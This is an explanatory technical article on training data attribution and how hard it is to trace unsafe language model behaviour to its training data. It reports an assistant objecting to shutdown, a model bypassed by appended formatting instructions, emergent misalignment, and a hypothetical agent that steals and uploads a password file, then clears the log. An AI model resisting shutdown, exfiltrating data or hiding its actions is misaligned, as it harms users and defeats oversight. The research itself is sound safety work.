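# The limits of tracing complex unsafe behaviour in language models to training data

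## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training examples?

Training data attribution is the study of which examples in a machine learning model's training data made the model behave as it does. An attribution method scores every training example by how much it contributed to a particular behaviour, such as a chatbot's false claim about a city. Someone then reads the highest-scoring examples. Engineers use these scores to find mislabelled data and choose what to train on next. More recently, safety researchers have used them to look for the sources of harmful behaviour in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

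Frank Hampel introduced the influence function into statistics in 1974 to measure how much a single data point can change a fitted result. Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Grosse, Bae and colleagues extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The largest models in earlier applications had about 300 million.

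### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters in stages, and each stage after the first starts from the checkpoint, or saved parameters, that the previous one produced. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and checkpoints for every stage.

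*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining a model to predict the next token over up to 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them crawled from the web. The team then midtrained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses the term for any intermediate phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a much larger midtraining phase, of about 1.9 trillion tokens, for one family of models. Both teams included assistant-like material at this stage. Olmo 3's mix contained instructions and worked reasoning, and K2-Horizon's contained data for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. A search confined to the fine-tuning data can therefore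 miss a model's first exposure to a behaviour.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. Preference training, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses prompts that each have one accepted and one rejected response, and trains the model towards the accepted response and away from the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a program or another model grades them. Training then makes the better attempts more likely.

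A "training example" can be a web document, a prompt with an example answer, a pair of competing answers, or a rollout, which is an attempt the model writes during training. Most attribution methods assume a fixed list of examples, so they are poorly suited to rollouts.

All the stages use the same mechanism. A loss measures how badly the model does on an example. In pretraining, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. A training step moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so each example pushes the model in a direction set by its own gradient. Two examples whose gradients point the same way have similar effects on what the model learns, at least for one small step.

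### The counterfactual question

Koh and Liang ask how a model's predictions would change "if we did not have this training point". The most direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again and comparing the two models. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million. Testing a single document this way would cost about as much again, and the corpus holds many millions of documents.

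A second difficulty, which no budget could remove, is that a behaviour has to be expressed as a number before anyone can measure a change in it. This number is usually called the target function, written φ (phi). A common choice is the log-probability the model gives to a particular response. If deleting a training example makes the response less likely, the example supported it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a training example's influence depends on the behaviour measured, the change made to the example, and how training then proceeds. They showed this with a simple classifier for pictures of clothing, which was small enough for them to compute the effects exactly. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight, and approximation error could not explain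 the difference. So when two attribution methods disagree, one of them may be inaccurate, or both may be accurate but measure different effects.

### The influence function

The influence function replaces retraining with a prediction of what retraining would do. Write θ for the parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Training on N examples looks for the θ that makes the average loss, J(θ), as small as possible. At that best point, θ*, the average loss is flat in every direction:

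∇J(θ*) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient. Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. Training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, and the best point shifts to a new place, θ(ε), where the new objective is flat:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Ask how this equation changes as ε grows from zero. The first term changes by H · dθ/dε, where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of J. The second term contributes ∇L(z). Together they must still make zero:

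H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

That is the movement of the parameters. Multiplying it by the gradient of φ gives the movement of the behaviour, which is the influence score:

score(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z) is the direction in which the loss on z rises, and the minus sign reverses it to give the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters. H measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ scales the push so that it moves the parameters little where the curve is sharp and far where it is shallow. In the sharp directions, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place, an effect Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. Finally, ∇φᵀ converts the movement into a change in behaviour by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

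When φ is the log-probability of a response, a positive score means that more weight on the example makes the response more likely. Papers use different sign conventions, however. When φ is the loss on a test question, a positive score means the example makes the answer worse, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, omit the minus sign because they score the effect of removing weight from an example.

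Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/N, and the predicted change in φ is −score/N.

H is hard to use in practice because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that makes 49 quintillion entries, too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between the layers of the network. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then re-estimates the strength of the curvature along each of the directions those tables define. A small constant added to the curvature, called damping, keeps the inverse numerically stable. Computing the product ∇φᵀH⁻¹ first also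 saves work, because this demanding step is then needed only once per behaviour, and each training example requires only its gradient and one multiplication.

The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters. Language models do not meet this assumption, and how much this reduces accuracy is a separate question.

### A worked example

Fitting a single value θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(z − θ)² gives their mean, 4. If the behaviour of interest is θ itself, ∇φ is 1. The gradient of the loss on an example is θ − z, which for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so H is also 1. The score of the 10 is therefore −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6. The formula predicts that deleting the 10 will change the fit by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5.

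The true answer is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The same sums for each of the other numbers give this:

| Example deleted | Score | Predicted fit | True fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| 3 | −1 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | +6 | 2.5 | 2 |

The formula predicts the direction of every shift correctly but underestimates its size, because it uses the curvature of all four losses together. Deleting the 10 removes its pull of 1.5 on the fit and also reduces the curvature by a quarter, from 1 to ¾. The formula accounts for the lost pull but not the lower curvature, so it divides 1.5 by 1 and predicts a shift of 1.5. The true shift is 1.5 divided by ¾, which is 2.

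The exact fit follows the curve θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε) as the weight changes, and the score is its slope at ε = 0. Extending that slope as a straight line errs in the other direction when the weight goes up, because it overestimates the change. For a second copy of the 10, the formula predicts a fit of 5.5, but the true value is 5.2.

When only one example is deleted, the error is large with four examples but would be negligible with a million. Experimenters usually delete more than one, though. In this mean-fitting problem, deleting k of N examples produces a shift N/(N − k) times the predicted one, so removing a fifth of the data has an effect 25% larger than predicted. This factor is the same for every group of a given size, so the formula still ranks those groups correctly. In a neural network, the factor may differ between groups of the same size, so the formula may rank them incorrectly.

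### Simple content and complex behaviour

In the toy example the behaviour was already a number, and some behaviours of language models come close to that. Sindlinger and colleagues studied facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and points of grammar, such as the choice of "himself" over "herself" after "the boy hurt". They chose properties that a filter can find in the training data and that individual examples contain, rather than properties that arise only from the interaction between examples. These two conditions are a good working definition of simple content, and an openly toxic reply mostly meets them. The insult is in the words of the reply, so its log-probability is an obvious choice of φ, and similar insults in the training data are obvious candidates for its source.

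Grosse and colleagues studied a harder case, in which an AI assistant, told that its experiment was over, said that it did not consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring training passages shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a story in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. This is at most suggestive evidence that the model learned to object to shutdown from science fiction. The researchers did not retrain the model without those passages, and they computed influence on the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant had produced the reply.

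The shutdown reply is a single piece of text, but complex unsafe behaviour is often spread over several actions. Suppose a coding agent, asked to repair a failing test, opens a password file it doesn't need, saves a copy under an inconspicuous name, uploads the copy an hour later with some legitimate results, and clears the log. Each command has a log-probability, but none need look alarming by itself because the harm lies in the sequence. Attribution run on the upload command alone might well return training examples about uploading files.

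Other behaviour appears only under certain conditions. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports a case in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused harmful requests. After preference training, it still refused them on their own, but it complied about 7% of the time when the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The instruction did not have to relate to the request; asking for formal English had the same effect. Nobody deliberately trained the model to do this. The developers had other language models write the responses in the preference data and another model grade them, and in some of the pairs the accepted response complied with a harmful request while the rejected one refused. Tracing this behaviour means explaining why the model responds differently to two prompts,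 and the log-probability of one compliant answer does not capture that difference.

The general trait that attribution researchers have studied most is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes models that gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored" after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. Fine-tuning on bad advice about careers or car maintenance has a similar effect. The training examples and the behaviour share no topic, so searching for examples that resemble the behaviour may not find the cause. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, the most upvoted answers also produced some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted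 ones, so the poor quality of the examples is not the whole cause.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the California penal code section for murder). Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, even though a person reading them would find only numbers.

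### Ways of scoring training examples

The most direct methods retrain the model without some of its training data and measure how its behaviour changes. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, removing a single example each time. The datamodels method, which needs less compute, trains thousands of models on different subsets of the data and fits a simple linear rule that predicts a model's behaviour from which examples it was trained on.

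Gradient methods avoid retraining by comparing the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters with the direction that would produce the behaviour. Influence functions with EK-FAC are one such method, and Xiao and Aranguri summarise several others that need less computation. TracIn leaves out the Hessian. It measures how closely the gradient of a training example matches the gradient of the behaviour at several checkpoints saved during training, then adds up the results. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and combines the results from more than one model. LESS also compresses the gradients, and it corrects for Adam, a widely used update rule that rescales each parameter's step. To apply LESS to OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri trained a small set of add-on parameters on 5% of the preference data, reduced each preference pair's gradient to 8,192 numbers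 and compared it with the gradients of 150 examples of the harmful behaviour.

Activation and probe methods use a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads text. Many traits seem to correspond to a direction in the space of those lists. Xiao and Aranguri's method takes the average activations over a harmful response, subtracts those over a harmless response to the same prompt, and averages the difference over 150 prompts. It does the same subtraction for the accepted and rejected responses in each training pair, then ranks the pairs by how closely their differences align with that average. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) puts such directions into the influence formula in place of a sample response, and also uses them alone as a less compute-intensive substitute for the formula.

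The remaining methods use only text. BM25 is a search-engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query, giving more weight to rare words. It doesn't involve a neural network, yet it can rival influence functions on factual queries. An LLM judge is a language model that rates each training example against a written rubric. Xiao and Aranguri had a judge rate the toxicity of both responses in each pair, then ranked the pairs by the difference between the ratings.

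| Family | Needs access to | Ranking depends on the model under study |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on subsets | Full data, training code, starting checkpoint, computing power for many runs | Yes |
| Gradient methods | Parameters, candidate examples, the training loss; for TracIn, checkpoints from during training | Yes |
| Activation and probe methods | Parameters, candidate examples, samples with and without the behaviour | Yes |
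| Text search (BM25) | Text of the candidates and of a query | No |
| LLM judge | Text of the candidates, a rubric, another model | No |

Tracing methods differ more than tenfold in price and running time. Xiao and Aranguri estimated that ranking OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs would cost $30 with their probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. Kowal and colleagues found that their simplest probe took 57 seconds on 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

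The last column of the table matters because a text-only method gives the same ranking whichever model is trained on the data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from several families on the same harmful advice and found that the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. If that holds generally, no method that uses the text alone can recover the whole ranking for every model.

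### Checking a score by retraining

An attribution score predicts how a training example affects a model's behaviour. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two common ways to check such predictions. One is to retrain on subsets of the data and see whether the scores predict the outcome. The other is to see whether the method ranks examples already known to be relevant near the top. The second test takes much less compute, but it can mislead, because a method that is better at finding known examples may not be better at finding the ones that change the model's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues tested this on an even mix of good and bad advice, comparing EK-FAC influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation of good from bad advice and 0.5 is guessing, WildGuard scored 0.9998 and EK-FAC scored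 0.9171. Yet when the researchers removed examples according to each ranking and retrained, WildGuard's ranking was no better than EK-FAC's at changing the model's behaviour.

A retraining test is the better check on claims about causes. Researchers change the examples that a method picks out, train the model again from the same starting point, and measure whether the behaviour changes. They usually delete the examples, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influential examples. Results also vary by chance with the starting values of any new parameters and the order of the data. To average out some of this variation, Paulo and colleagues ran each condition 12 times, with four initialisations and three orderings.

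A retraining test also needs a comparison, because deleting a large block of data changes a model whatever the block contains, and a fall in harmful behaviour might have nothing to do with the ranking. The random-removal control repeats the test with an equal number of examples chosen at random, and only the difference between the two results is evidence for the method. In Xiao and Aranguri's tests, the unmodified model complied with 7.63% of the harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction. With 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs removed, the rate was 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, so a change of one percentage point would have been very weak evidence that a method worked.

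They also tried swapping the accepted and rejected responses in a pair instead of deleting the pair. Swapping 30,000 pairs at random, without any attribution, lowered the rate to 4.96%, about a third below the original. A method for selecting which 30,000 pairs to swap therefore has to bring the rate below 4.96% to improve on random selection.

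## How well does attribution work when the target is simple?

An attribution method is easiest to judge when the experimenters already know which training examples it should rank highest. They can plant those examples themselves, or they can choose a property that a filter can find, remove every sentence that has it, and check that a model trained on the rest fails to learn it. Both approaches require a simple target, so these experiments give a favourable estimate of how well attribution works.

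### Grammar

Sindlinger and colleagues chose four points of English grammar and filtered each one out of a corpus of openly licensed text. For each point, they trained two small GPT-2-type models from the same starting values, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. They repeated this with models of 125 million and 356 million parameters and corpora of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

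The tests were pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model passed if it gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The researchers kept the pairs that the full model passed and the filtered model failed, since there the removed sentences had probably made the difference. An influence method then scored up to five million training sentences twice for each pair, once against the acceptable sentence and once against the unacceptable one, and ranked them by the difference. The measure of success was the share of the top ten that had the property. With 5.6 billion tokens, the results were:

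| Property | Acceptable / unacceptable | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50.4% |
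| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30.3% |

Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" and "ever" that normally need a negation or a question nearby. Wh-islands here concern question words that cannot be separated from their noun. The last column shows K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without its final correction. K-FAC did best on all four properties. GradSim, which leaves out the curvature, reached 77% on existential "there" but only 12% on reflexives.

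BM25, the word search, scored 100% on reflexives, but the test made this easy. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive, so a word search ranked by the difference returns sentences that contain "himself". The researchers' filter counted every such sentence as a hit because it checked only for the words. On wh-islands BM25 only matched the best influence method, and on the other two properties it did worse.

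K-FAC's 30% precision on reflexives also understates how well it worked, because many of the misses were relevant in a looser way. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it teaches a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Precision on reflexives was higher in the models trained on less text, and Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that models draw on more of these related constructions in larger training runs. Some of the test pairs may also have been poor. The filtered model failed 354 reflexive pairs that the full model passed, but it also passed 103 that the full model failed, so part of the difference between the two models was probably chance. The researchers trained each model only once, which makes this hard to rule out.

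Most of the hits closely matched the test sentence. In the largest runs, 96% of the reflexive hits contained the same reflexive as the test sentence, and 79% of the hits for negative polarity items contained the same item. Shared wording helps attribution when the target is grammatical but hinders it when the target is an abstract trait.

For two of the four properties, the ranking also depended on having the unacceptable sentence to subtract. Without it, precision fell substantially for those two but barely changed for existential "there" and wh-islands. Someone investigating a real model's output would have to supply the alternative output themselves.

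### Facts

Facts were harder. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact, the model had to rank the right answer first among about 32 candidates in each of three phrasings. It did this for 659 of the 3,221 facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences.

The researchers then removed every sentence that mentioned both entities of a known fact. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity was very common. The retrained model still knew 398 of the 659 facts, so removing the obvious evidence did not erase most of them. It also correctly answered 158 other facts that the full model got wrong, in some cases because the removal had eliminated a competing answer. For example, removing "Warsaw" could lead the model to choose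 "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

For the 261 facts that the model did lose, sentences mentioning both entities made up at most 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences. On the openly licensed corpus, where only 52 facts qualified, the figure was at most 35%. Both figures are far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up about 1% of either corpus, but most of the top-ranked sentences still did not mention both entities.

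With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten results mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. One reason is that much of the probability of "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" depends on the probability of the word "Poland". Any sentence that contains "Poland" trains the model to produce that word, and far more sentences contain it than contain both names. This general tendency to give common answers, which researchers call a prior, can account for part of a model's success.

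The scoring is a second reason. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length so that examples with unusually large gradients would not dominate the ranking. This also made a single mention count for more in a very short text. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten.

The researchers counted every single-entity sentence as a miss, even those their own filter had removed because they might support the fact. The low precision therefore reflects both sentences that the method ranked too high and sentences that helped but did not state the fact.

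### Word search against influence

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) set up fact tracing as a test for language models, with BM25 as a baseline. Sindlinger and colleagues note that BM25 outperformed TracIn. BM25 has kept its lead at a much larger scale.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, a gradient method that gives less weight to whatever the test questions have in common, such as their template. The researchers tested it on a model of 8 billion parameters, searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for ones that stated each of 5,415 facts. A fact scored 1 if the first result stated it, ½ if the second result was the first to do so, and so on. The average score, called mean reciprocal rank, was 0.365 for TrackStar and 0.592 for BM25,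 which ranks sentences by the words they share with the query.

Chang and colleagues then gave the finished model one more training step on each retrieved sentence and measured how much more probable the right answer became. TrackStar's sentences raised the probability 2.2 times as much as BM25's. They also raised it more than sentences that the dataset listed as stating the fact. The researchers conclude that stating a fact is different from influencing whether a model predicts it.

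The extra-step test somewhat favours TrackStar. It measures what would change the finished model, and TrackStar computes its gradients on the same model. A sentence from which the model learned the fact early in training may have little further effect on it. A retraining test would avoid this problem, but it required too much compute at this scale.

Some of TrackStar's results make sense on inspection. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, so the model may have been guessing from the name. Other results look like noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and games.

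Attribution accuracy also depends heavily on the number of candidates. In a replication with 300 distractors per fact, TRAK reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401, but this fell to 0.001 when the candidates were all 19.6 million sentences.

Some of the gap between influence methods and word search comes from how the methods add up their scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes experiments with invented facts, where the researchers knew which documents taught each fact. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1.

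Only a few tokens in each document contained the evidence, so averaging over the whole document diluted it. The usual loss diluted it further. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the token's negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore contributes a hundredth of what it would under negative log-odds, even if that token states the fact. The researchers switched to negative log-odds as the loss and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the recovery rate of a simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00.

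The switch to log-odds also helped on ordinary facts. Removing EK-FAC's top-ranked documents and retraining lowered the model's accuracy by 30% when the documents were ranked with the usual loss, and by 46% when they were ranked with log-odds and the ten-token limit.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also found that the training examples that state a fact can differ from those that most influence the model's answer. The benchmark tests attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. On ordinary facts with a model of 1 billion parameters, BM25 placed 86% of the supporting examples in its top 50, and LESS placed 17%. When the researchers removed each method's ten highest-ranked examples and retrained the model, it still answered 36% of the questions correctly after BM25's removals and 30% after LESS's.

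In another version of the experiment, some answers were consistently replaced with wrong ones, which gives word search less of an advantage. For instance, several facts whose answer was Italy now had the answer Canada, and the model began to answer "Canada" to new questions about Italy. The gradient methods generally found the altered examples better than BM25 did. In a model with 8 billion parameters, removing the ten examples ranked highest by gradient similarity for each altered answer reduced the false answers to 1%, compared with 27% after removing BM25's top ten.

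### Toxic and biased examples

The filtering task in DATE-LM is the closest of these tests to a safety problem. Jiao and colleagues hid between 66 and 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned models on the mixture. The unsafe examples came from one of three datasets: ToxicChat, XSTest-response or JailbreakBench. The researchers used 10 to 30 further examples from the same dataset to query each attribution method, and tested whether it ranked the hidden ones near the top. They compared these rankings with those of safety classifiers such as WildGuard.

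They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which 1 is perfect and guessing scores less than 0.01 because so few examples are unsafe. In a harder version of the task, they added 66 to 121 conversations in which an assistant refused a harmful request. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the averages over the three datasets were:

| Method | Type | Without refusals | With refusals |
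|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Activation similarity | Compares the model's activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | Attribution | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC | Attribution | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Classifier | 0.269 | 0.253 |

The refusals hardly affected the classifiers, but they made the attribution methods much less accurate. A refusal shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with an unsafe answer to the same sort of request, but it should teach the opposite behaviour. Deleting LESS's top-ranked examples from this mixture would also have removed some of the model's safety training.

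The choice of query mattered even more. When Jiao and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own unsafe answers as the query instead of examples from the dataset, LESS's score on XSTest-response fell from 0.724 to 0.006 for the Pythia model, which is about what guessing would achieve. This is worrying because an investigator normally starts with something the model wrote and has no sample of the training data that caused it.

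The retraining test was more encouraging. The researchers removed each method's top 30 examples, without the added refusals, and trained again. They had GPT-4o grade the new models' answers and counted the share that received the worst of five grades. Removing LESS's top 30 gave the lowest share in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it cut the share on ToxicChat prompts from 41% to 23%, while removing WildGuard's top 30 cut it to 27%. On XSTest-response, removing LESS's top 30 cut the share from 86% to 72%, while removing WildGuard's left it at 86%.

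Although WildGuard was better at finding unsafe examples, LESS was better at finding the ones that affected the model's behaviour. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the researchers reported no random-removal control and averaged over five rounds of generating answers, which does not capture the variation between training runs. One result was also implausibly good. The 8-billion-parameter model gave worst-grade answers to 32% of ToxicChat prompts when its training data included none of the unsafe examples, nine points more than after LESS had removed just 30 of them. Either the measurements are noisy by several points, or some of the harmless-looking conversations that LESS removed were also harmful.

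LESS also had three advantages. Unsafe answers are easy to recognise, so the researchers could assemble a query that closely resembled what they were looking for. They had put the harm into fewer than a hundred examples, so removing 30 could make a real difference. They also had a list of those examples to check the rankings against. Someone who discovers a harmful behaviour in a finished model may have none of these advantages. Even for ordinary facts, the second advantage is only partial, since 398 facts survived the Wikipedia filtering.

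### Influential examples that lack the property

The sentences that mention only Paris, or only the boy's knee, may have influenced the model, or the method may have ranked them too high. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, settled this question for grammar by retraining. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences with EK-FAC and used a filter to identify those that contained the construction. Sentences with the construction made up at most 34% of the 60,000 ranked highest, and 5.7% for the median phenomenon.

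They then set the direct examples aside, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and trained again. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of starting values, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. The loss was also bigger than from removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest.

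Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, but lowered the scores for the other phenomena by a median of only 0.3. The sentences were therefore supporting that behaviour specifically, even though the filter had not flagged them as examples of it. If none of the top-ranked sentences resembles the behaviour, that alone does not show that the attribution method has failed.

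However, how much the influential sentences differed from the tested construction depends on the filter. One test of agreement contrasted "this sketch" with "this sketches". One influential sentence, "It is not positioned to compete with those products", has the same kind of agreement. Dai and colleagues counted it as indirect evidence only because the filter's list of nouns did not include "products". In other cases the difference was structural. To learn that "themselves" refers to "patients" when a relative clause separates them, the models drew on simpler sentences such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

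## How can a many-step or context-dependent behaviour be turned into something to score?

The sentence pairs in the grammar tests provided an obvious target function φ. There is no obvious φ for a coding agent that steals a password file and clears the log, so the investigator has to choose one. An exact influence score can still be useless, because it explains changes in the chosen φ, which may have little to do with the harm.

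### Long responses

The usual φ for an unsafe reply is the log-probability of its text. This is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is a sum with one term per token. Suppose a chatbot writes 400 tokens of advice about sleep, and eight of them are harmful because they tell the user to double a dose. The gradient also includes terms for the other 392 tokens, which carry grammar, layout and a friendly tone.

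In a rough model, every token's gradient has a length of 1, and the eight harmful ones all point in a single direction of their own, so they add up to 8. If the 392 ordinary gradients pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel and add up to only about 20, the square root of 392. But ordinary tokens in similar replies share features such as layout, and the parts of their gradients that reflect those features do not cancel. If each ordinary gradient has a component of just 0.2 along one shared direction, those components add up to about 78, almost ten times the harmful tokens' total.

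We can compare this reply with two training examples of the same length and layout, only one of which contains the same harmful advice. We measure similarity by the cosine between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Part of the gradients compared | Harmful example | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.943 | 0.938 |
| Everything except the shared direction | 0.145 | 0 |
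| Harmful tokens only | 1 | 0 |

When the comparison includes everything, the harmful example leads by 0.005, and a small difference in style could reverse the order.

Real gradients seem to behave similarly. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares the gradients of whole datasets and finds that format affects their similarity more than content does. The pattern held across training stages and model sizes. LESS, the compressed-gradient method, accordingly favoured training examples in the same format as its target. If the query is a harmful answer written as a numbered list, many of the examples LESS returns may also be numbered lists.

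*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* identifies this dilution as a key limitation of using attribution to find unsafe data. It distinguishes critical tokens, which make a text unsafe, from neutral tokens, such as function words and harmless facts, which any fluent text needs. Neutral tokens add noise to the gradients or activations that attribution methods compare. Its method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces this noise in both the training examples and the unsafe target examples before comparing them.

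The researchers tested denoising on two tasks, filtering out jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safety training) and detecting gender bias. It improved the attribution methods significantly, enough for them to outperform the best existing detectors, most of which rely on moderation classifiers. Dilution may therefore explain part of the best classifiers' lead over LESS and EK-FAC in Jiao and colleagues' tests.

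Denoising helps only if some tokens are unsafe and others are not, as in the advice to double a dose. In the password theft, an honest programmer might type each of the commands, so there may be no critical tokens to keep.

Other researchers score tokens or passages separately. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses activations and their gradients to attribute an undesirable output at the level of single tokens as well as whole examples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that, in a model trained with reinforcement learning, the direction of the behaviour was present in the gradient of one trigger token but disappeared in the gradient of the whole response. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* proposes keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, but this fix applies to the training documents, and a long target needs a similar one.

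### Many steps

An agent's transcript is longer still, and each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose the password theft takes four steps: opening the file, copying it, uploading the copy and clearing the log. If the agent takes each step with probability 0.9 once it has taken the previous one, it completes all four in 0.9⁴ = 66% of runs. If the probability of any one step drops to 0.6, the completion rate falls to 44%. The log-probability of the sequence, which is the sum of the steps' log-probabilities, falls from −0.42 to −0.83.

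Influence scores add up, but effects on the rate of a many-step behaviour do not. Suppose that deleting one group of training examples lowers the probability of the first step to 0.6, and deleting another group lowers that of the second step to 0.6. Each deletion alone reduces the rate by 22 percentage points. Together they reduce it to 29%, a fall of 36 points rather than the 44 obtained by adding the two effects. The effects add exactly on the log scale, which is a reason to prefer the log-probability.

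For very small changes and a single possible sequence, the rate and its logarithm give the same ranking of training examples, because one gradient is a multiple of the other. But a score based on one recorded run can mislead when the agent can do the same harm in several ways. Suppose the agent steals the file with one upload command in 5% of runs and with a different command in another 5%, and the recorded run used the first. A training example that shifts three percentage points from the second command to the first makes the recorded run 60% more likely and gets a high score, even though the agent still steals the file in 10% of runs.

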